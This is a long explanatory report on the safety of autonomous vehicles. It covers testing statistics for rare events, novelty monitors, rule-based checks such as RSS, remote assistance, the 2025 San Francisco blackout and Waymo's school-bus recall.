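NHTSA estimated that US traffic had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. A fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound on its estimated death rate down to that level. With one death, it would need about 395 million miles.

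This test is hard to pass. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. The chance would be 22 percent for a fleet twice as safe and 74 percent for one ten times as safe. A test of freeway safety would require more miles, because freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, and miles driven in cities would not count toward the total.

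Estimating the rate takes far more driving than bounding it. O'Kelly and colleagues give the usual formula for an event with probability *p* per mile and a relative error *e*:

miles ≈ 1 ÷ (*p* × *e*²)

If an event happens once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 10 billion miles to measure its rate with a typical error of 10 percent. Random counts typically vary by about their square root, so the fleet has to record about 100 events for the variation to be 10, or 10 percent of the count. Even then, the estimate would be off by more than 10 percent about a third of the time. At 5 million miles a week, the driving would take 38 years.

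| The event happens once in | Miles without an event to bound its rate at that level | Miles to estimate its rate to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 3 million | 100 million |
| 10 million miles | 30 million | 1 billion |
| 100 million miles | 300 million | 10 billion |

Measuring risk per encounter instead of per mile can take much less driving. If a fleet handled 300 closed lanes in a row correctly, the same rule would put its chance of failing at a closure below 1 percent. A large fleet might do that in days, if it met enough different closures.

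The rule also applies to checking Waymo's search of its recordings. To show that unusual scenes make up less than 0.03 percent of the recordings the filters discarded, reviewers would have to watch about 10,000 randomly chosen miles of them and find no such scenes.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are a problem for training as well as for testing. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, define the curse of rarity as the problem that nearly all the data contain no information about the events that matter. They distinguish it from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the possible combinations multiply so quickly as more things vary, such as the weather, the road and the behaviour of each nearby vehicle, that any amount of data is sparse.

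In their analysis, a share ρ of the training examples is safety-critical. As in the argument by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, the adjustments from ordinary examples average out to zero but add noise, which would disappear if training left those examples out. Liu and Feng prove that

variance with ordinary examples ≥ (1 ÷ ρ) × variance without them

If one example in a million is critical, ordinary driving makes the average adjustment at least a million times more variable. This factor depends on adjustments from critical and ordinary examples typically being the same size. Liu and Feng find that plausible at the start of training, when the network's internal numbers are still random. Later, the network gets most ordinary situations right and their adjustments should shrink, so the true factor is probably smaller.

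One remedy is to train and test only on critical events, which requires defining them. According to Liu and Feng, they must include near misses as well as crashes, because a network needs near misses to learn what prevents a crash. Even in a drive that ends in a crash, most of the driving is ordinary until another driver does something dangerous.

Importance sampling helps with testing, but the variance of its estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Liu and Feng say this is why most such tests cover only short scenes with a few moving vehicles.

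In 2023 Feng, Liu and colleagues published a method for testing longer drives, called dense reinforcement learning. The vehicles around the tested car drive normally nearly all the time. A trained network selects when one of them makes a dangerous maneuver, and importance weights correct the result afterwards. To train this network, the researchers cut the uncritical moments out of simulated drives and joined the critical ones together, so that nearly every example was informative. They tried the method with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that it measured safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic would. If the same speedup applied to the 10-billion-mile estimate, the test would require between 100,000 and 10 million miles.

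Such a large saving depends on the model of normal traffic being accurate for rarely recorded manoeuvres, and on the researchers' definition of a critical moment including everything that leads to a crash. The car's software received the simulated vehicles as data, not images, so the test left out failures to see or recognise something. Measuring the risk of an end-to-end model that drives from cameras would require realistic rendered images.

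Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, used dense reinforcement learning to predict failures of a simulated moon lander and a walking robot. Their data contained more than 10,000 ordinary samples for every critical one, and their predictions beat those of older methods. Both tasks are far simpler than traffic. They also applied dense reinforcement learning only to runs in which the critical event happened, which in driving would leave out the near misses that Liu and Feng want to include.

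### The chance of meeting something new

A fleet will also meet kinds of incident that it has never recorded. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate how often such things happen while they were breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Applied to a fleet, the Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all incidents seen

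Failure types that have appeared only once could easily not have appeared at all, so the number of them indicates the total probability of types that have not yet appeared.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 incidents, and 60 of them are the only one of their type. About 6 percent of future incidents should then be of a type not yet recorded. If the fleet has an incident every 100,000 miles, it will meet a new type about every 1.7 million miles, or several times a week for a large fleet.

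The estimate assumes that incidents are independent and that their mix stays the same. It also depends heavily on how people sort incidents into types. For example, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. That incident is a new type if engineers give traffic breaks their own category, but otherwise it is another closure. With categories as broad as Waymo's eleven, every type would soon have many examples and the estimate would fall to zero, even though the cars would still encounter surprises. The types should be narrow enough that a car that handles one example can be expected to handle another of the same type.

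When the distribution of events has a heavy tail, more driving lowers the chance of meeting a new type of event as slowly as it lowers a model's error. The estimate of that chance ignores severity, so a new type may be harmless.

### What a software update does to the evidence

Every calculation from past miles assumes that the system has not changed since it drove them. Suppose a fleet covers 5 million miles a week and receives new driving software every four weeks, so that each version drives 20 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the upper bound on a version's death rate is 15 per 100 million miles, more than 12 times the human rate. To claim a lower bound than that, the company has to count miles from earlier versions, and so assume that no update has made the car more dangerous.

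How reasonable it is to count miles driven before a software update depends on what changed. If engineers alter a hand-written rule about school buses, they can often show that freeway merging runs the same code as before, so the old freeway miles still count. Retraining an end-to-end network can change its response to any situation, including ones the engineers didn't mean to affect, which makes it much harder to tell which old miles still apply. An end-to-end system may therefore need more new evidence after an update than a modular one, even if the two are equally safe.

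Miles already driven can also become much less useful for measuring risk without any change in the software, as Waymo's city miles did when the company opened freeway rides to the public.

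## What protects the car when its learned driving fails?

Testing cannot find every rare failure, so developers add other protections to the learned driver. They limit where and when the car drives, monitor its input for unfamiliar scenes, check its planned path against rules, program it to stop when it cannot continue, and employ people to respond to its requests for help. A protection that depends on the system recognising an edge case tends to fail in the same situations as the learned driver.

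### Limits on where and when the car drives

A restricted operational design domain (ODD) limits when and where the car may drive before it sets off. In October 2026, the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* reported that Tesla had extended its robotaxi service in Austin by one hour, to 11 p.m. Asked why the cars could not run later, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

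A closing time protects a kitten whether or not the car's cameras can see it, because the car isn't driving after that hour. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways worked the same way. Such limits rely on the people who set them, rather than the car, to recognise the danger.

Such limits also rule out a lot of harmless driving, and they seldom remove the danger completely. Tesla's 10 p.m. closing time in Austin only reduces the number of kittens its cars meet, because night falls there before 10 p.m. all year and the cars already drive in the dark. Limits tied to events also need advance notice, and a list of planned roadworks will not include a lane that police closed five minutes ago after a crash.

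### Can a network detect that a scene is new to it?

The simplest warning sign is low confidence. A network that labels objects gives each possible label a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a label = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

A neural network can be more confident about a strange object than about a familiar one. Suppose a familiar object scores 6 as a cone, 2 as a pedestrian and 1 as a plastic bag. The network gives "cone" a probability of 97.6 percent. If an object unlike any in the training data has the same features twice as strongly, the scores double to 12, 4 and 2, and the probability of "cone" rises to 99.96 percent. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the familiar labels share all of it unless engineers provide a label for "none of these". In 2019 Hein and colleagues proved that, in a common type of network, confidence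 climbs towards 100 percent as inputs move very far from the training data in almost any direction.

A planner that chooses among several paths can use a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over them:

entropy = −sum of *p* × log(*p*)

Two equally likely paths give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99 percent preference for one gives 0.06. But a high value does not necessarily mean the scene is new. For a car behind a slow truck, staying and overtaking may be equally good, and both are safe.

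Developers can also train several networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The outputs tend to match where the training data was enough to determine them and to differ elsewhere. This comparison catches some cases where a single network is confident but wrong. However, networks trained on the same recordings can learn the same shortcut. If all of them learned to overtake slow vehicles, they may all output a plan to overtake a patrol car that is holding back traffic.

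Another monitoring method measures how far the network's internal numbers for a scene lie from those for the nearest training scenes. It works well for unfamiliar sights, such as a frozen road or an overturned boat, but much less well for new combinations of ordinary things, such as a stop sign in a road worker's hand. If the network never learned to represent whether the sign's pole stands in the ground, its numbers for this scene will be close to those for an ordinary stop sign, and the monitor will not flag it.

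Koopman thinks machine learning is by nature over-confident in edge cases, and he calls the problem far from solved.

### Misses and false alarms

Whichever score they use, engineers have to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. A low threshold misses few unfamiliar scenes but produces many false alarms. Researchers often set the threshold to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar examples in a test, then report how many familiar ones also trigger the alarm.

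Even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms on the road, because nearly every moment of driving is familiar. Suppose a monitor checks the scene once per second, and the car meets an unfamiliar scene for one second in every ten hours. If the monitor misses 5 percent of unfamiliar scenes and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of familiar seconds, it will produce about 360 false alarms for each unfamiliar scene. Many would come in bursts, since one second of driving resembles the next, but passengers would still notice them. Reducing this to one false alarm in ten hours would require a rate of about 1 in 36,000, and a threshold that strict would miss more of the unfamiliar scenes.

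Outsiders cannot work out either rate for a commercial fleet. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, seven US developers all refused to say how often remote staff help their cars. Even that figure would leave out the times a car should have asked for help and didn't.

In one test, adding an uncertainty monitor made a driving model fail more often. *AutoAgent0*, whose main subject is a different safety system, tested the monitor on the model SparseDriveV2. The monitor slowed the car when the probabilities of the candidate paths were too evenly spread or the top two were too close. Over 160 routes from Fail2Drive, the simulator test with matched familiar and changed routes, the success rate fell from 63.8 to 46.3 percent. On the familiar routes, where a good novelty detector would seldom have intervened, it fell from 75 to 60 percent.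 This was one simple monitor with one run per route, so the result is weak evidence of how well the best monitors can perform.

False alarms can also hurt people. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* summarises TechCrunch's analysis of workplace injury records. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Test drivers for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described abrupt braking for nonexistent road debris. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal for the distance driven. Waymo also pointed to its test mileage. The records do not show whether novelty monitors caused any of this braking, but a monitor that brakes for every false alarm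 would add to it.

### Keeping a distance that no forecast can upset

A rule-based check tests the learned driver's proposed path against conditions that people wrote down, so it does not depend on whether the scene is familiar. The best-known set of such conditions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

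"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" estimates that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car is a thousand times safer than human drivers. The paper therefore proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which is meant to give a guarantee that engineers can prove. RSS promises that the car will not cause a crash and will allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. It does not promise that the car will never be in a crash, since a car in the middle of dense traffic cannot stop others from hitting it.

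*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the RSS rule for the smallest safe gap behind another car:

gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ (2*b*) − *u*² ÷ (2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *u* is the speed of the front car and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car might accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at at least *b*, while the front car might brake as hard as *B*.

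In one example, two cars travel at 30 metres per second (67 miles an hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. The rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the front car at 8.

gap = 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. By then it could be travelling at 31.5 metres per second, and it would need another 124 metres to stop. The formula then subtracts the front car's braking distance, 56 metres. Since the formula already allows for the hardest braking by the front car, the rear car does not have to predict what that driver will do.

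Most of the 83 metres comes from the assumption that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. If both could brake at 8 m/s², the gap would shrink to 21 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave such values to discussion with regulators. A developer who assumes the rear car can brake harder gets a shorter gap, but the guarantee then fails on roads too slippery for the car to brake that hard.

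At 30 metres per second, 83 metres is a gap of 2.8 seconds, which is long enough for another driver to move into in busy traffic. If a car five metres long enters the middle of it, the car behind is left with about 39 metres. RSS then requires a "proper response", which here means braking until the gap is safe again. If the car slows by 2 metres per second, it needs about 22 seconds to regain the missing 44 metres, and another driver may cut in before then. Drivers behind it also have to slow down or overtake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic, but the gap the formula requires can be shortened only by using different values.

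*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification, the mathematical proof that a model never reaches an unsafe state, to the RSS rules. It covers cars following each other and cars approaching head-on in the same lane. In the head-on case, both cars must act to avoid a collision. With the values above, each would need 139 metres to stop, so they would have to start about 279 metres apart. The rule gives little protection against a wrong-way driver who doesn't brake.

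### What the rule cannot check

The proof assumes that the system has the correct positions and speeds of other vehicles. If the system fails to detect a stationary truck, it cannot measure the gap to that truck. A smaller error, such as overestimating the front car's speed by 10 percent, reduces the calculated gap from 83 to 71 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing subsystems that can each detect every object. If each missed one object in 1,000, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same object only one time in a million. This works well for random errors but less well for edge cases, because heavy spray can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time, and an object missing from one network's training data is probably missing from the other's.

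A rule about distances would also let a car pass between two cones. Engineers would have to add a rule that treats a line of cones as a wall, and the perception system would have to detect the line. At 30 metres per second, the formula requires 139 metres to stop for a stationary object. If the cones came into clear view at 150 metres, the system would have about a third of a second before the car reached that distance.

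### Learned drivers with a check attached

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, calls its approach "Verifiable AI". Its engineers have described a design in which one component proposes many paths and a learned component ranks them. Written rules, which Aurora calls invariants, exclude paths that the truck must never take. These rules still apply when the learned component is confidently wrong, whereas NVIDIA's design switches to a rule-based system only when the model's confidence drops.

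Both still need a correct picture of the road, and AutoAgent0 measures how much that matters. It leaves the driving model unchanged and adds three components. Separate detection software compares camera and lidar data and uses a language model to judge whether the detections make sense. A rule-based verifier scores each planned path for collisions, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. If the verifier rejects every path, a recovery planner takes over. The language model selects a manoeuvre from a fixed library, such as braking, creeping forward, steering around an obstacle or reversing. The planner then computes a path for that manoeuvre and submits it to the verifier, and can revise the path if it is rejected.

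The table shows the effect of adding these parts to SparseDriveV2 one at a time. The figures average Fail2Drive's familiar and changed routes.

| Set-up | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the rule-based verifier | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With the recovery planner as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
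| The complete system with perfect detection | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The verifier alone prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed fewer routes because the verifier can only reject a path, and the car then needs an alternative. Better detection improved both figures, because the verifier no longer overlooked some road users or rejected paths over objects that weren't there. The recovery planner helped more cars finish the route but nearly tripled the collisions, since steering around a blockage is riskier than waiting behind it.

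Perfect detection then raised success by another seven points, which is consistent with the objection to RSS that a check is only as good as its information. *AutoAgent0* also tested a simple RSS monitor that braked whenever the gap was too short. With this monitor, the success rate fell from 63.8 to 55.6 percent, though the driving score rose slightly, from 66.7 to 69.5.

The complete system helped weak driving models most. On the changed routes, it raised UniAD's success rate from 27.6 to 69.0 percent and the much stronger BridgeDrive's from 75.0 to 85.3 percent. In a second test with 280 photorealistic scenarios, it raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8 to 63.6 percent, but the model's comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0.

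This is strong evidence that a separate check can help a learned driving system recover in situations missing from its training, at least in simulation. But the researchers also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and stationary obstacles, so some of the gain came from better perception. The slow recovery decisions are acceptable for a car that has stopped behind a blockage, but a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres during a two-second decision.

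### Why stopping is not always safe

The term "minimal risk manoeuvre" means only the least risky option still available. In February 2026 Senator Markey asked developers about their remote staff, and several described this manoeuvre when they replied. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck whose request goes unanswered would perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that its cars find a safe place to pull over if they lose a stable connection.

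A car that stops in its lane is mostly a nuisance on a quiet street, but on a freeway other drivers approach it at 65 miles an hour. They may not realize at first that it has stopped, because a stationary car looks much like a slow one from a distance. At that speed, an attentive driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs about 114 metres to stop. Someone following a truck at 60 metres may not see the stopped car until the truck swerves around it, when there is far too little room left to stop.

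Other vehicles often hit stationary robotaxis, even in ordinary use. The Los Angeles Times counts 186 Waymo crashes reported in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, and the Waymo had stopped in 82 of them. Those 82 include cars waiting at traffic lights, and most of the year's crashes caused no apparent injury. The figures do not separate freeways from streets, so they don't show how risky it is to stop on a freeway, but a similar collision at freeway speed would be much worse.

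Pulling onto the shoulder is usually better than stopping in the lane, provided there is a shoulder. Road crews often close it along with a lane, and some bridges have none. The car also has to change lanes to get there, which depends on the perception and planning that may just have failed. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and the manoeuvre, which was meant to reduce risk, made her injuries worse.

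Waymo's head of operations, McNamara, told Markey that specially trained staff can prompt a car stranded in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles. By February 2026 they had used this tool only in training. At that speed and a 15-degree angle to the road, a car would take about 16 seconds to move sideways by one lane, while traffic passed at 29 metres per second.

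A car can detect a dead sensor or a lost connection without interpreting the road, so this protective manoeuvre suits equipment faults well. It suits edge cases less well, because a car that treats a closed lane as open detects no fault that would trigger it.

### Asking a person for help

Koopman writes that remote assistance has four requirements. The car must detect when it needs help, which again depends on novelty detection. The assistant must understand the scene, and may have to replay what happened before the request, for instance to find a "road closed" sign the car has already passed. The assistant also needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem. Finally, companies must keep assistants' mistakes rare, because the car often can't correct them.

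Waymo's letter says that an assistant's answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Koopman expects a complex scene to take tens of seconds or longer. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in ten seconds, twice the distance at which the cones came into view. Waymo agrees that assistance is not meant to prevent collisions in real time. On a freeway, an assistant can help a car that requests help early or has already stopped, but not one that detects the closure only on arrival.

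The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey worries more about latency, the delay in sending a signal. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Other companies' averages range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. No federal rule sets a limit. The concern is justified for remote driving, but latency seems less important for advice, since the extra tenth of a second from the Philippines is small compared with the seconds an assistant needs to look and decide.

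Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Aurora, Waymo and Zoox say that their assistants only advise, and that the vehicle decides whether to act on the advice. Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort. Karen Steakley writes in Tesla's reply to Senator Markey that an operator can take over only when the car is stopped, and can drive it at no more than 10 miles an hour. At that speed, an operator could move a stranded car out of a junction, but on a freeway the car would be exposed to much faster traffic.

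### How many helpers are enough?

Waymo (2026) said it has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half are in the Philippines and that Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. Tesla and Aurora named the cities where their assistants work but gave no numbers.

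One assistant for 43 cars can be enough on a normal day. Suppose 50 cars need help at a typical moment and their problems are unrelated. The number needing help would usually vary by about √50, or 7, and would exceed 70 less than half a percent of the time. This calculation no longer applies when one event confuses many cars at once, because their problems are then related.

Developers maintain that their cars are safe without help from remote assistants. Waymo says that most requests come when the car could use more context, and that the car resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. Zoox says that its robotaxis can pull over without a connection. Koopman disagrees and considers the assistants essential to safety. If Waymo is right, it could support its case by publishing how often an assistant's answer changed what the car did, but it treats such figures as trade secrets.

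### When the helper is wrong

The clearest documented mistake happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. An empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed illegally, and there was no crash.

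The car had behaved correctly until it received the remote assistant's answer, and without an assistant it might have kept waiting. Markey's office cites the case as evidence against the developers' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the assistant had a US driver's licence or saw outdated information. The lack of a US licence seems an unlikely explanation, because the staff Waymo allows to hold foreign licences work in the Philippines.

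The assurance holds better for suggested paths than for answers to factual questions. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait, as one did in a video that Waymo cites. But when a car asks a factual question that it cannot settle itself, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Koopman gives the example of a car that asks whether a traffic light is red. A safer design could require two assistants to agree before a car resumes driving past a possible school bus, though this would mean a longer wait and more staff.

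Waymo says it withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. It also says TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025. These measures can make errors rarer, but Waymo has not published an error rate to show by how much.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

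SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a harsher account in its summary of a March 2026 public hearing. It reports that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That would be half the fleet Waymo had in six cities two months later, so the figure may count stalls rather than separate cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

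As a rough calculation, if 1,500 requests arrived together and all 70 of Waymo's assistants worldwide worked through them, taking 30 seconds on each, the last car would wait about 11 minutes for help. By then, the first cars would have reached other dark signals and might have sent new requests.

In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed. That seems right about the individual car, which recognised the dark signal and had a rule for it. The failure came from a whole fleet following the same cautious practice at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded more broadly that governments need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operation.

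Adding more assistants might not have been enough to clear the streets. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have had to free them in a particular order. Assistants who handle one car's request at a time, then return to a pool for the next, would struggle to coordinate that.

Waymo apologised at the hearing and cited the surge in requests. It has since adjusted its driving system, trained more hotline staff and begun to rank problems by urgency. It had already announced an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. The update should shorten the queue by removing some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced out of caution. Waymo has not disclosed how often those checks caught a mistake, so it is unclear whether removing them makes the cars less safe.

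Koopman wants companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and puts fewer robotaxis into service when the assistants approach their limit. This is sensible when demand builds over an hour or two, but in a sudden blackout the cars are already on the road when the requests arrive.

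## Do repairs to edge-case failures hold?

Limits, checks and remote helpers contain a failure but don't change the learned driving model, so it will probably fail again in the next similar scene. To repair the fault itself, engineers start with one bad drive and develop new software for the whole fleet.

Suppose a car stops for a school bus, then drives on while the bus's red lights are still flashing. Engineers first reproduce the wrong decision by replaying the recorded sensor data through the car's software. To test a repair, they need a simulator in which other traffic reacts to the car, because staying stopped changes what the traffic around the car does next.

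Engineers then look for the cause of the failure. In a modular or hybrid system, they can inspect what each part passed to the next, and might find that the system labelled a bus correctly but forecast its movement wrongly. An end-to-end model has fewer intermediate outputs to inspect. Engineers can instead change one thing in the scene at a time, such as by hiding the bus's stop arm, and see which change alters the model's plan.

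The cause determines which further examples they need. They search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes, generate more in simulation, and either retrain the model or change a rule. The new version then has to pass tests on scenes that have nothing to do with buses, because retraining can break behaviour that used to work:

new failures = old failures − repaired + newly broken

Suppose the old version fails in 2,000 of 100,000 test scenes, and retraining fixes 1,200 of those but causes failures in 700 scenes the old version handled. The new version fails in 1,500 scenes, a quarter fewer than before, but 700 of those failures are new. In 2021 Yan and colleagues found such "negative flips" in image classifiers, even after updates that clearly improved overall accuracy. Developers therefore have to compare the two versions scene by scene, then release the new one to a few cars before the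 rest.

### Making more examples of a rare failure

Finding similar scenes is hard when a company has only one or two recordings of a failure. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes two tools for this, Meteor and Genario.

Meteor is a group of AI agents that analyses driving video. It finds a failure, proposes a cause and writes search queries for other scenes where the same cause should apply. In Mobileye's example, a model had overlooked hazards on the road. Meteor hypothesised that the model gives too little weight to small, low or ambiguous obstacles, especially when they are far away or blend into the surface. If the model also fails in the scenes the queries retrieve, Meteor treats the weakness as systematic and selects training examples from those scenes.

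The hypothesis is the valuable part because, without it, an engineer who saw a missed strip of tyre might train the model only on tyre strips and leave it just as likely to miss a plank. But Meteor searches with a vision-language model, so it may overlook scenes that such a model also misreads. Mobileye also excludes "black swan" events, its term for combinations so unusual that they will practically never recur. Other protections must handle those events.

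Genario takes the failure, its presumed cause and its triggering conditions, and generates photorealistic scenes with obstacles of other shapes, sizes and positions. It then varies the light and weather. Mobileye says the two tools let it improve performance rapidly where it matters most, but does not report how much either has reduced failures. The best measured support for the general idea is still the experiment by Zheng and colleagues with deliberately chosen demonstrations, but it used real recordings rather than generated scenes, and the test was open-loop.

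World Engine, from the research group OpenDriveLab, rebuilds difficult recorded scenes in simulation, varies them and continues training the driving model on the results. Waymo announced a generative simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, and produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change a scene with written instructions, for instance to add snow or an animal.

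Snow and darkness are easy to vary in training images, and varying them helps if the car failed because it could not detect the bus properly. But according to Waymo's own account of its school-bus failures, the cars detected the bus and interpreted it wrongly. More images of the same bus in different weather would have done little to correct that fault.

### A car that thought it was in the way

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. According to recall report 25E084, which Waymo wrote and NHTSA published, this feature did not cause cars to drive on after stopping for a school bus until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, a stopped car could classify itself as blocking the school bus and drive on to clear the path.

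The feature had not changed, only the predictions it received. Engineers who tested the new predictions in isolation might well have found them more accurate on average and still released the software with the fault. This complicates the earlier argument that more of the old evidence for a modular system stays valid after an update, because unchanged code can behave differently when another part sends it different inputs.

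Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first event it later attributed to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo on a side street stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta case (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency reasoned that a fleet driving about 2 million miles a week had very probably done the same thing before.

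Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix before its next regular update, and it updated the affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The report doesn't say whether Waymo retrained a network or wrote a rule to do this.

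Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from the seven weeks between 25 September and 14 November. At 2 million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A trial release to 5 percent of the fleet would cover 100,000 miles a week and produce about one citation every twelve weeks. Staged release catches faults that show up every day, but it is a weak safeguard against one this rare unless the company also looks for unticketed violations.

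### The violations that followed

The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year. In one case, according to the district, a student had just walked in front of the car and was still crossing the road (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient.

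On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had paused its service at those hours, had a fix, and would file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later, after every affected car had received the new software. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the update had made the cars "better than human drivers" around school buses.

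The violations continued, and the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The NTSB's preliminary report includes two of them, on 12 and 14 January, the second involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March, when children were boarding.

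At least one of these had a different cause from the one the recall addressed. On 12 January the car did not move until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer, so it would have passed the bus even if the November correction had worked. Other causes apparently existed before the August update that Waymo blames. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta "since May", which seems to put the first of them months before that update. So the recall probably fixed one cause of the violations but not others.

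The school district also tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses, but the attempt did not work, according to the headline of a March 2026 Wired report by Aarian Marshall. Koopman cites the report and treats the attempt as an example of training that fails to fix an edge case.

In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency explained that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date Waymo said the remedy was complete (quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026 (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

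The fact that most of the incidents came after the correction does not show whether it worked, because the second period was much longer than the first. The August software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the correction, and roughly 35 school weeks followed before the query. With a fleet of constant size, more than half of the incidents could fall in the second period even if the weekly number had dropped by 70 percent, and more than half would also fall there if the correction had achieved nothing.

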